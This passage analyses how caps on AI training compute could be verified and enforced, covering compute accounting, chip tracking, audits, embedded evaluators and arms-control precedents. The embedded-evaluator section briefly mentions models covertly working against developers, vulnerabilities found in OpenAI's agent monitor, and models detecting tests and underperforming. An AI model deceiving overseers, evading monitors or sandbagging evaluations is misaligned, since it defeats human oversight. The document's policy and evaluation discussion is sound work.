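The parties would first need a common way to count training compute. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading developers founded in 2023, recommends counting every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. Developers would leave out operations repeated only to save memory and those used on versions of the model that they later discard. They could calculate the total from the model's design, or multiply the number of days their chips worked by each chip's peak speed. The second method is less precise because chips rarely run at their peak.

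The Forum would accept approximations that together change the total by less than 5 per cent. That margin is reasonable for a trigger threshold but awkward for a cap, because a developer that reported 9.8 × 10^25 FLOP might have used 1.03 × 10^26. The one per cent overrun in the opening example would also fall within the margin. The parties could solve this by prescribing a single formula and treating its result as final. Otherwise, to be sure of complying, a developer would have to aim about 5 per cent below the cap.

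Leaving out discarded versions would also matter more under a cap, because the developer has learned from those versions even if the final model contains nothing from them.

Inspectors then need to know where the chips are. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe two methods. In the simpler one, inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Governments could start this immediately if they let each other's inspectors in. In the more sophisticated one, a chip proves roughly where it is by answering signals from servers at known locations. If a reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres from the server, because no signal travels faster than light. This second method requires chips that can resist tampering by a government, which existing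 ones probably can't.

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, because few companies can make advanced chips. A bill in the US Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require location tracking for exported chips. It has passed a House committee, and senators have added a version to their defence bill, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*. Because the bill is about exports, it would not require tracking of the chips that American companies keep at home.

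The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would combine information about chips from sources including supply records, compulsory reports, electricity use, whistleblowers and espionage. Governments could also demand "challenge inspections" of sites they found suspicious. No inspectorate currently does any of this for AI.

Knowing where the chips are does not reveal what they are doing. Scher and Thiergart's answer is compute accounting, in which a data centre keeps a register of its work and shows that too little unexplained chip time remains for a forbidden run. MIRI's figure of 730 days for 16 H100s to reach 10^24 FLOP implies that a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 1.17 million chip-days. A data centre with 20,000 H100s has 7.3 million chip-days a year. To rule out a secret run of that size, inspectors would have to establish what the chips were doing for at least 84 per cent of the time:

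(7.3 − 1.17) / 7.3 ≈ 0.84

A one per cent overrun is far harder to rule out in this way. It takes about 11,700 chip-days, which the same data centre could supply in 14 hours, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99.8 per cent of the centre's time over the year. Compute accounting could therefore show that nobody had secretly trained a second large model, but inspectors would need detailed records of the declared training run to discover that it had slightly exceeded the cap.

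The calculation also assumes a single data centre. Several sites can contribute to the same training run, and their unexplained hours add up, so Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small sites.

Inspectors could check the register by repeating part of a declared job in a data centre that both sides trust and comparing the results. They could also restrict how much data passes between groups of chips, leaving enough for answering users' questions but too little for training a large model across the groups. A third option is to attach a secure processor to each chip, which would check the chip's memory against the declared work without revealing the contents. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, but warned that the vast majority of the methods they examined needed years of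 research.

amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* reports that researchers are now developing components and pilots, for example to prove that certain chips only run existing models and do not train new ones. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that distinguishing broadly between running and training models is not enough to exclude hidden development, and that verifiers need evidence about individual jobs that nobody can alter afterwards. This evidence would make verification more reliable, but it would also bring inspectors closer to what developers most want to protect.

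Inspectors who can enter a data centre, question its engineers and read their code need less verification technology than inspectors who must check everything from abroad. Scher and colleagues therefore want inspectors to have continuous physical access to chips at first, and to rely more on checks built into the chips once suitable chips exist. Until then, a government would have to let foreigners into buildings that may also hold military secrets and customers' data, so verification may be politically impossible for several years even though it is technically possible now.

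### Auditing a compute budget

Auditors of a compute budget have to find out why the company used its chips, as well as how much. Larsen and Dean propose a procedure for this, which they call Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures:

1. The company logs every job that runs on its chips. The entry includes who ran the job, on what type of chip and for how long. For some jobs it also includes the model, the data and whether the results feed into later training.
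2. It converts the hours into a common unit, such as hours on an H100, because an hour on a newer chip buys more computation.
3. AI systems and people classify each job as capabilities research or something else. The company also estimates how much compute stood idle, including spare machines and new ones that it had not yet put to use.
4. The company publishes the percentages.
5. An independent auditor checks them.

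The conversion rate between chips affects whether a company complies. Suppose a company runs 10,000 H100s and 5,000 newer chips for 30 days and counts each newer chip as 2.5 H100s, for a total of 16.2 million H100-hours. If its capabilities research uses 2.43 million of these, all on the older chips, the share is exactly 15 per cent. But if the auditor counts each newer chip as only two H100s, the total falls to 14.4 million and the share rises to 16.9 per cent. Neither conversion rate is obviously wrong, since a new chip may be much faster at some tasks than at others. The parties should therefore agree on the rates in advance.

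Classification is the harder problem. Suppose a safety team trains a model to find security flaws so that it can monitor other models. The training may also make the company's next product better at programming. Under Larsen and Dean's broad definition, this would be capabilities research. They do not think doubtful cases matter much as long as no other category lets a company greatly improve its models.

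That may be true for a voluntary disclosure, where readers can judge doubtful cases for themselves. It is less convincing if a company could face a large fine for reaching 16 per cent. If 13 per cent of a company's compute clearly goes to capabilities research and another 4 per cent is in dispute, the total could be anywhere from 13 to 17 per cent. The auditor could publish rulings on difficult cases, as tax authorities do, so that companies would at least know how to count similar work in future.

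An auditor can check a random sample of the log instead of every job. If the true share is 15 per cent, a sample of 400 hours of chip time would estimate it to within about 3.5 percentage points at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, and a sample of 5,000 hours to within about one point. This works only for jobs in the log. To find out whether any are missing, the auditor must compare the log with the company's purchases, rental contracts and electricity bills, much as inspectors would for a ceiling on training runs.

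The procedure is only a design so far, though companies presumably already keep some of these records to allocate chips among teams. The public would see only a few percentages, but the auditor would see which experiments the company ran and with what data. A competitor that knows roughly how many chips the company owns could also use the percentages to work out how much compute the company devotes to research. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists information about compute and training as too commercially sensitive to publish. Anthropic could hardly make these disclosures without relaxing that position.

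### Comparing log-perplexity between companies

A developer measures its model's loss throughout pretraining, so auditors could in principle watch the loss fall and intervene before it reached the cap. They would need a test text that nobody could train on beforehand, because a model trained on the text would predict it unusually well and might appear to breach the cap when it had not.

Microsoft made the only comparison between companies so far, by measuring its own MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's text, where it scored 0.819. Suleyman, as quoted by thezvi, put this in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol and called Microsoft's access to the text a special case. The comparison showed that two companies can use the same measure when both want to, but no independent auditor has yet measured companies that might prefer a different result.

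In a working system, an independent body would keep the text secret and convert the results to bits per byte to allow for different tokenisers. It could run the test inside a secure part of a chip that only executes code both sides have approved. This would hide the text from the company and the model's parameters from the testing body. Scher and Thiergart expect basic versions of this soon, but doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a government. The testing body would also have to check that it had the right model, for example by comparing a digital fingerprint of the model's parameters with one taken during training.

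The choice of test text affects which developers appear to comply. Pachocki concedes in his post for OpenAI that the company's own code would be a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what those models were trained on. A Chinese developer could reasonably make a similar objection to a test consisting only of American software. A mixture of languages and subjects would be fairer, but the parties would have to agree on its proportions.

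A short text also gives a less precise score. Suppose that the loss on individual tokens varies with a standard deviation of 1.5. The margin of error at 95 per cent confidence is then

1.96 × 1.5 / √n

where n is the number of tokens. It is about 0.009 for 100,000 tokens and 0.003 for a million. The true error would be larger, because neighbouring tokens are not independent. Even so, a million tokens would easily distinguish a score of 0.76 from one of 0.73. They could not settle a dispute about whether a model had reached 0.699 or 0.701.

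The test text will need replacing from time to time, in case some of it leaks. The testing body could run several older models on both the old and the new text to find out which new score corresponds to the old cap. Thezvi thinks it is acceptable at first for scores to be comparable only between models from the same company. Such scores would be enough to show whether OpenAI was speeding up, but the parties could not use them to enforce a common limit.

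Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains that pretraining scores have usually been trade secrets. OpenAI published its figures after deciding that the need for shared safety measures outweighed the help they gave competitors. Microsoft followed with its score on the same text, and Kaplan included a loss curve for Anthropic's models in his reply of 4 December. Scores therefore seem easier to give up than training methods or model parameters. A single score shows how good a base model is without revealing how the company built it.

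### Evaluators inside the companies

A capability cap requires someone to test the strongest models, including those a company uses only internally. The AI Futures Project proposes letting third parties run these tests, which would include private benchmarks that companies cannot prepare for. Outsiders have tested models before release for years, but since September they have also begun working inside the companies. Amodei called this "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments" in an essay quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026).

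Anthropic first chose the consultancy Accenture. On 15 October it announced that METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's, and on 16 November OpenAI named four assessors of its own in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The work they have taken on differs considerably:

| Company | Evaluator | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Accenture | Embedded evaluation, led by its AI business Faculty |
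| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| OpenAI | METR | Alignment and monitoring in the largest reinforcement learning run |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | What happens inside models during training |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests |

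No cap exists, so none of them is checking one, but their terms give some idea of how much an inspector might see.

METR's terms at Anthropic are more generous. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that six METR researchers received company computers, office space and the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk teams use. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, though it can require them to remove information in a few narrow categories. METR may tell the public whether it thinks a removal was justified. Employees may not share customers' data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture.

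The last exception would make a compute cap harder to verify. If "architecture" includes the number of parameters, METR could not calculate training compute from the standard formula and would have to rely on chip records. The exception matters less for a capability cap, because evaluators can test what a model does without knowing how it is built.

According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. The confirmation rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it would make it harder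 to act on an employee's warning about a secret training run.

In September, Altman promised assessors access like an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to staff, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an agreed list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything substantial. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. For now, the arrangement looks more like a series of supervised research projects than an inspection.

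Auditors' financial ties to the companies they assess are another difficulty. Anthropic will fund Accenture's evaluation directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. An auditor that hopes to sell its client other services has a reason to avoid conflict with that client.

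Gyges argues that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic, because METR has too few staff, its employees have social ties to the company, and Anthropic can withdraw its access. The article appeared a month before Anthropic announced METR's terms. METR is free to publish, which answers part of the objection, since Anthropic could not quietly suppress a bad report. But Gyges is right that METR has no power of its own. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which officials work permanently inside the largest banks. A bank would be in serious legal trouble if it told those officials to leave, but an AI company that did the same might only be embarrassed.

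Even limited access can let outsiders find problems they could not find without it. One employee each from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities.

Two further sources of error could lead evaluators of a capability cap to underestimate a model. They might fail to bring out what it can do, for example because they give it poor tools or too little time, so a model that stays below the cap in their tests could exceed it when others use it. A model might also detect that it is being tested and perform worse than it could. A cautious agreement would therefore treat a score slightly below the cap as a possible breach, and inspectors would need to repeat the tests when methods improved.

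### What could happen after a breach

The mildest response to a breach is publicity. If an auditor reported that a company had used 25 per cent of its compute for capabilities research after promising to stop at 15, customers, employees and politicians could judge the company for themselves. Publicity costs little and needs no new law, but its effect is unpredictable. Some customers might prefer the company that broke its promise, since it would probably have the better model.

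In an essay of 6 September, before he proposed a limit on perplexity, Pachocki called for voluntary commitments to become compulsory standards that auditors, governments or international bodies would enforce (Mink, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*).

Stopping a training run is the most direct remedy because it prevents the dangerous model from existing, but inspectors must notice the breach while the run is still going. If a run takes 90 days to reach a cap of 10^26 FLOP, exceeding the cap by one per cent takes less than 22 more hours. A monthly inspection might catch a developer that intended to use ten times the permitted compute, but it would almost certainly miss one that intended to go over by one per cent.

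Once the model exists, an authority could still order the company to delete it. The Federal Trade Commission did something similar in 2021, when it made the photo company Everalbum delete facial recognition models it had developed with users' pictures without proper consent. The company's engineers would still know what they had learned from the model, and the authority would have to make sure that no copies remained.

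A government could also cut off the supply of chips. A US rule of 16 November requires a licence to supply advanced chips to foreign data centres that give Chinese companies access to more computing power than about 760 H100s provide. Existing providers have 90 days to obtain licences or face export restrictions. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that such remote access supplies about a fifth of China's AI compute. At MIRI's rate, 760 H100s would take more than four years to reach 10^26 FLOP, but only about 15 days to reach the 10^24 FLOP ceiling in MIRI's draft.

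The rule shows how a government might penalize breaches of a cap, though it is not itself such a penalty. It works only if it is enforced, and ChinaTalk doubts the Commerce Department will do that. A violator could also keep using the chips it already owns. The United States has far more control over China's supply of advanced chips than China has over America's, so China would need other leverage, such as its dominance in processing rare-earth metals. Otherwise, only the United States could enforce the cap.

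Private companies that jointly punished a breach, for example by asking Nvidia to stop supplying a competitor, might be organising an illegal boycott. Governments have more freedom to impose sanctions, but sanctions take time to work, and an AI project might finish within months. Sanctions also harm people who had no part in the breach. The United States and China trade so much that serious sanctions on one would also hurt the other.

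Scher and colleagues propose the strongest enforcement. If pressure failed to stop someone from working towards superintelligence, their treaty would let governments use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project. They do not specify these means, but compare them with past interventions to stop violations of arms control agreements. They argue that superintelligence could kill everyone, and that even a 10 per cent chance of this would justify measures that would otherwise be unacceptable.

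The main objection is that attacking a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons might start a catastrophic war. Article 2 of the United Nations Charter also forbids the use of force between states, with narrow exceptions for self-defence and action authorised by the Security Council. The United States and China can both veto such action. An attack on a visible data centre might also persuade a government to hide the next one. Iraq began a larger and more secret nuclear weapons programme after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981.

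Scher and colleagues' argument also depends on how close the violator is to superintelligence, which the cap does not measure. A country that trains a model with 1.01 × 10^24 FLOP has broken their treaty, but other governments can infer almost nothing from the overrun about whether a catastrophe is near. They would need separate evidence of the danger before using force. The treaty could impose only inspections and fines for exceeding the cap, and require evidence about the model itself before stronger measures.

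### How large a penalty would have to be

The economist Gary Becker argued in *Crime and Punishment* (1968) that people weigh what they would gain from an offence against the punishment and their chance of receiving it. Suppose a developer expects to gain $10 billion by breaking a cap and has a 40 per cent chance of being caught. A fine of F deters it, if it cares only about money and is indifferent to risk, when

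0.4 × F > $10 billion, or F > $25 billion.

If the authorities also take away the $10 billion when they catch the developer, the fine needs to exceed only $15 billion. Raising the chance of detection to 80 per cent could halve the original fine. But the 40 per cent has to be the chance that inspectors detect the breach, a court finds the developer liable and the developer pays. If inspectors detect 40 per cent of breaches but can prove only half of those, the fine must exceed $50 billion. Judges are also likely to demand stronger proof as the fine gets larger.

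The European Union's AI Act allows much smaller fines. Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company would need a turnover of more than $833 billion to face a fine above $25 billion. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, so its maximum fine would have been about $10.5 billion. With a 40 per cent chance of detection, the expected fine would be about $4.2 billion, less than half the gain in the example. For a company with revenue of $60 billion, it would be $720 million.

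The comparison is slightly unfair because the Act contains no cap on training, and its penalties are for breaches of its own duties. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in Europe or order the provider to withdraw it, which might cost a large company more than the fine. But the company could still make money from the model elsewhere and use it for research. A fine based on turnover is also a poor measure of what a particular breach was worth.

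By the same arithmetic, if the extra training from a one per cent overrun is worth $2 million and the chance of detection is one in a thousand, the fine must exceed $2 billion. Few courts would consider this proportionate. The parties would do better to improve their records of declared training runs, or to accept that penalties will not deter very small breaches.

Fines also fall on shareholders, while managers decide whether to break the cap. A manager who expects to collect a large bonus and leave before anyone discovers the breach may take a risk that is bad for the company. The parties could require executives to personally certify the training figures, as American law already requires chief executives to certify company accounts.

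### Duties without penalties, and penalties without duties

The chance of detection affects whether the developer will stop at 10^26 FLOP, but not whether it has a duty to stop. Exceeding the cap would break the developer's promise to its competitors even if no inspector could detect it, and a treaty would be legally binding even without a court or sanctions to enforce it.

A threat can make a developer comply with a cap it has no obligation to follow. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart describes a gunman who orders someone to hand over his money. The victim may be obliged to obey, in the sense that he has no reasonable alternative, but he has no obligation to. Similarly, a Chinese developer that never accepted a cap might stop at 10^26 FLOP because it would otherwise lose access to American chips. That threat would give it a strong reason to stop, but no duty to the United States.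 Any duty of fair play would come from having benefited from others' restraint.

Penalties can even weaken an existing sense of duty. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten Israeli day-care centres where some parents collected their children late. Six of the centres introduced a small fine. The number of late parents there roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres abolished the fine. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had come to see lateness as a service they could buy.

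An AI company might treat a modest fine the same way, especially if its lawyers and accountants make the decision. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small enough to look like a fee for using one per cent more compute. The parties could make this misunderstanding less likely by requiring a violator to stop using the model as well as pay, so that no company could buy permission to exceed the cap.

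## Have earlier limits and pledges been kept?

Governments have often agreed on numerical limits that marked no real line between safe and dangerous. Some of these limits lasted for years although no court could punish a breach, while others failed despite binding treaties and the threat of fines. AI companies have never agreed on a cap, but they have made other joint promises, and researchers have checked how well the companies kept them.

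### Battleships of 35,000 tons

In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty to end an expensive race to build battleships. It fixed the total tonnage of each country's battleships and limited any new one to 35,000 tons. Nobody thought that battleships became much more dangerous just above this limit, and it is not clear why the negotiators chose it. Britain had been planning ships of about 48,000 tons. According to Navy General Board, a naval history site, the British negotiator Arthur Balfour accepted two 35,000-ton ships in place of two of these, in exchange for scrapping four older ones. Britain also kept HMS Hood, which already weighed more than 41,000 tons.

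The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited new battleships to 35,000 tons, was legally binding but provided for no inspections. Each navy reported the weight of its own new ships, and the others could not easily check. The limit held at first, mainly because the treaty also banned most new battleships for ten years. Britain's two new ships came in slightly under 35,000 tons. Compliance worsened when other countries began building again in the 1930s. Italy's Littorio, begun in 1934, was officially 35,000 tons but ended up at about 40,000.

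Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, list breaches of the treaty's other limits. Two American aircraft carriers had a limit of 33,000 tons each but weighed closer to 36,000. The Americans relied on a clause that let navies add 3,000 tons to existing ships for protection against air and submarine attack. This was a generous reading, since they were turning unfinished battlecruisers into carriers. A Japanese and an Italian cruiser each exceeded their announced weight by 20 per cent. Downs and colleagues also count the giant Japanese battleship Yamato, but Japan began building it in November 1937, after the treaty had ended. They report that the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations, and that domestic politics discouraged it from responding to those it knew about or suspected.

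The treaty also left a large gap, because ships of up to 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns did not count as battleships, and countries could build as many of them as they liked (Costlow, 2022, *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*). Naval Gazing (2018) traces this limit to an existing class of British cruisers. Navies soon designed cruisers to weigh as close to 10,000 tons as possible. The countries did scrap many battleships, so Arms Control Wonk (2012) seems too harsh in arguing that the treaty merely redirected the competition into heavy cruisers and submarines. But a cap on pretraining could similarly redirect AI developers into reinforcement learning.

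Japan resented having to accept a smaller fleet than Britain and the United States. In December 1934 it gave two years' notice that it would leave, which ended the treaty for everyone. Britain, France and the United States kept the 35,000-ton limit in a new treaty in 1936, but added a clause that let them exceed it if other countries did. In 1938, after Japan refused to disclose what it was building, they used this clause to raise the limit to 45,000 tons without breaking the treaty.

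### Nuclear tests of 150 kilotons

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty on 3 July 1974. Both governments wanted an agreement to show for a summit that had failed to produce a larger one. The treaty limited nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) explains how the two sides arrived at that limit. The director of the American arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Before the Soviets could reply, Henry Kissinger raised the figure because the American defence secretary insisted on at least 150.

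Seismologists could have monitored any of the three limits from abroad. The highest was probably chosen because it interfered least with American weapons development. It also removed a possible Soviet advantage, since large tests in Nevada damaged buildings in Las Vegas, while the Soviet Union could test on a remote Arctic island.

The limit did not take effect until spring 1976. Until then, both countries were free to test larger bombs, and the United States tested some at two to seven times the coming limit. If AI developers knew a cap would start in two years, they might similarly bring their largest training runs forward.

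The US Senate did not consent to ratification of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty until 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December. Until then, the United States and the Soviet Union were obliged only not to defeat its purpose. But in 1976 each had separately announced that it would observe the limit while awaiting ratification, according to FAS's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*. Over the next 14 years, the United States carried out about 220 underground tests and the Soviet Union about 278.

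Whether the Soviet Union kept to 150 kilotons became a long dispute about measurement. American seismologists estimated the size of a Soviet test from the shock waves that reached other countries, using a formula of the form

M = A + B log q + bias correction

where M is the seismic magnitude, q is the yield in kilotons, and A and B are constants from earlier tests. The formula needs a correction because the hot rock beneath Nevada absorbs more of the shock than the rock beneath the Soviet sites. The same bomb therefore looks bigger in Kazakhstan than in Nevada. When the Americans exploded an 80-kiloton bomb in Alaska, where the rock also absorbs less, the Nevada formula put it at 300 kilotons.

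From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* cited estimates well above 150 kilotons in support. Evernden and Marsh's *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (1987) attributed the high estimates to geology. The government was using a correction only about half as large as the data suggested, so that it would be unlikely to miss a violation. Van der Vink and Paine agree that with the best correction, all the Soviet tests were consistent with a yield of 150 kilotons or less. The largest were very close to 150, which suggests that the limit constrained Soviet testing and that the Soviet Union respected it.

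Officials also misunderstood the margin of error. Estimates from a single method could be wrong by a factor of two, so officials told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might have been 300. But a 300-kiloton test had less than a 1 in 40 chance of being measured at 150 or below, and about the same chance of being measured at 600 or above. A government that cheated could not control the direction of the error. Combining three independent methods would have reduced the margin of error from a factor of 2 to about 1.5 (2^(1/√3)).

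In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union measured an American nuclear test together. The on-site method that the Reagan administration preferred gave 155 to 163 kilotons, above the 150-kiloton limit, while the Soviet seismic stations gave 140. The State Department declared that the test complied. An AI inspectorate could have similar trouble converting figures between different chips or tokenisers.

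### A treaty that never took effect

The SALT II treaty had an even weaker legal basis because it never entered into force. Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed it in June 1979, but after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to postpone its debate. The treaty allowed each side 2,400 long-range missiles and bombers, falling to 2,250 by the end of 1981. No more than 1,320 of these could be missiles with multiple warheads or bombers with cruise missiles. The figures of 2,400 and 1,320 came from a 1974 meeting in Vladivostok, where President Ford and Brezhnev looked for numbers that both armed forces could accept.

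The United States and the Soviet Union kept to most of the SALT II limits for about seven years, including a year after the treaty would have expired. Ronald Reagan had campaigned against the treaty, but in 1982 he promised not to undercut it as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. Both sides could count missile silos and submarines by satellite, and the United States dismantled old submarines to make room for new ones. However, the Soviet Union never cut its roughly 2,500 missiles and bombers to the agreed 2,250, and the United States accused it of developing a forbidden new missile.

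In May 1986 Reagan announced that the SALT II treaty would no longer guide his decisions. On 28 November the United States put one more bomber with cruise missiles into service, which raised its total under the treaty from the limit of 1,320 to 1,321, an excess of less than 0.1 per cent. The extra bomber made almost no military difference, but it confirmed that the United States no longer considered itself bound. If a developer openly exceeded a cap by training at 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP, competitors could reasonably draw the same conclusion about the developer, even if they agreed that the model was harmless. They would not have to exceed the cap in response, just as the Soviet government announced that it would keep to the SALT II limits for the time being.

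### A deficit of 3 per cent

The European Union's limit on government deficits, 3 per cent of GDP, began in Paris. In 1981 François Mitterrand's new government wanted a simple rule for turning down ministers' requests for money, and Guy Abeille, a young finance ministry official, helped to invent one. In CounterPunch's *How Europe's Budget Straightjacket was Born* (2014), he recalls that he and his colleagues thought of the figure in less than an hour, "without any theoretical reflection". The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 adopted it for countries that wanted to join the euro.

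Economists later found a justification for it. If a country runs a deficit of d per cent of GDP every year, and its economy grows by g per cent a year before adjusting for inflation, its debt eventually settles at about

debt / GDP = d / g.

If a country runs a deficit of 3 per cent of GDP every year and its economy grows by 5 per cent, its debt settles at 60 per cent of GDP. That was the Maastricht Treaty's debt limit and close to the European average at the time. With growth of 3 per cent, the same deficit leads to debt of 100 per cent. The treaty's deficit limit stayed at 3 per cent when European growth slowed, so it allowed more debt than its defenders had in mind. A fixed compute cap would similarly allow more capable models as training methods improved.

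The EU's limit on budget deficits, 3 per cent of GDP, worked best before the euro existed. Italy cut its deficit from about 7 per cent of GDP in 1996 to 2.7 per cent in 1997, partly through a special "euro tax", because it wanted to be among the first members. Germany worried that countries would relax once they had joined. Its finance minister, Theo Waigel, proposed a 1 per cent limit after entry, with sanctions for countries that exceeded it, according to CVCE, a research centre on European integration. The Stability and Growth Pact of 1997 kept the 3 per cent limit but provided for fines of up to 0.5 per cent of GDP.

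In 2003 Germany and France both had deficits of around 4 per cent of GDP, above the EU's limit of 3 per cent. The European Commission recommended the next step towards sanctions, but the decision belonged to the member states' finance ministers, who suspended the procedures against both countries on 25 November. Each country could vote on the other's case, though not on its own. The European Court of Justice annulled the suspension in July 2004, but it could not make the ministers adopt the Commission's recommendations. In 2005 governments made the rules more flexible but kept the 3 per cent limit. Governments later set fines at zero for Spain and Portugal, which had failed to bring down their deficits.

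The French and German breaches of the limit were public. But governments report their own deficit figures, and these can be wrong. In 2004 Greece admitted that its deficit had been above 3 per cent in 1999, the year whose figures had helped it qualify for the euro.

### Limits that became stricter

The 1987 Montreal Protocol restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, especially chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) recounts that the parties first agreed to halve their consumption of CFCs from 1986 levels by 2000. In June 1990 they replaced this target with a complete phase-out by the same year. In 1992 they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996.

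The parties could move so quickly because the protocol requires them to review the limits against new science at least every four years. A special majority can then tighten the limits on chemicals that the protocol already covers, and the change binds every party without further ratification. A compute cap would need a similarly quick procedure.

Four years after the Montreal Protocol was signed, only about half the member states had fully reported their consumption of CFCs, as it required. Most of the others were developing countries that lacked the expertise to do so, and the parties responded with technical help. They had also set up a fund to help poorer countries replace the chemicals. Trade restrictions on countries outside the protocol gave governments a further reason to join.

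Scientists can also check total CFC emissions independently by measuring the gases in the air. In 2018 they noticed that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell again. No comparable method exists for measuring the world's total training compute from outside.

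### What made the limits hold

These five agreements differ in several ways that matter for an AI cap:

| Limit | Legal status | Could others see a breach? | Cost of keeping it | How it changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35,000-ton battleships | Binding treaty | Hardly | High for countries that wanted larger fleets | Higher limit under a clause in the next treaty |
| 150-kiloton tests | Unratified for 16 years | Yes, though not exactly | Low after the early large tests | Stayed the same |
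| SALT II | Never in force | Mostly, by satellite | Low | The United States abandoned it |
| 3% deficits | Binding, with possible fines | Usually, but sometimes late | High in a weak economy | Same number, more flexible rules |
| CFCs | Binding treaty | Yes, through reports and measurements of the air | Fell as substitutes became available | Votes made it stricter |

Legal force did not determine whether a limit held. The United States and the Soviet Union kept to unratified nuclear limits for years, while France and Germany broke a binding rule that Germany had wanted to make stricter. This is not a reason for developers to prefer an informal cap, because even the unratified treaties gave each side a precise text to compare with the other's behaviour, and the Montreal Protocol's legal procedure for revising limits contributed greatly to its success.

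Detecting a breach helps only if someone is willing to respond. In 2003, European finance ministers had all the information they needed but did not want to punish two of the largest members, and they might one day need the same leniency themselves. If AI companies judged each other's breaches, they could have the same conflict of interest.

Italy's efforts to qualify for the euro in 1997 suggest that it helps to offer parties something they value only if they comply. Europe could refuse to admit a country to the euro, but it could not credibly threaten to expel one later. An AI agreement could provide a continuing benefit, such as chip access that the parties grant for a few months at a time.

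### What does a good record prove?

Even a perfect record of compliance may show very little about whether limits change what governments do, because governments choose which limits to accept. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with a school board member who wants to know whether rehearsals matter. She attends concerts in her district, where orchestras now rehearse 75 per cent less, and in a neighbouring district that made no cuts. Orchestras in both districts make few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She has not considered that her own district's orchestras may have switched to easier music.

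They argue that states do the same with treaties. An agreement's depth matters most, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would otherwise have done. A shallow treaty needs little enforcement because states gain little by breaking it.

Suppose ten developers sign a cap of 10^26 FLOP. Eight never intended to exceed it, and one of the other two breaks it. Compliance is 90 per cent, but the cap has changed the behaviour of only one developer. Among the two that had planned to exceed it, compliance is 50 per cent. Judging such a cap would therefore require knowing what the developers had planned before they signed. Anthropic's disclosure that it trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP is useful evidence of this kind.

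Several of the limits above look shallow by this standard. Downs and colleagues calculate that SALT II still allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. They also cite research suggesting that the Montreal Protocol's original limits mostly confirmed cuts that polluters were already prepared to make. This objection is weaker for the complete phase-out that followed, though by then substitutes had made compliance cheaper.

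Downs and colleagues use a model of trade policy to show why deeper agreements need more enforcement. Two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent and can punish a violation by returning to high tariffs for a time. To sustain a 5 per cent reduction, they need to threaten only two periods of punishment. The largest reduction they can sustain, even with permanent punishment, is about 37 per cent. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but in general the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating as a treaty becomes more ambitious.

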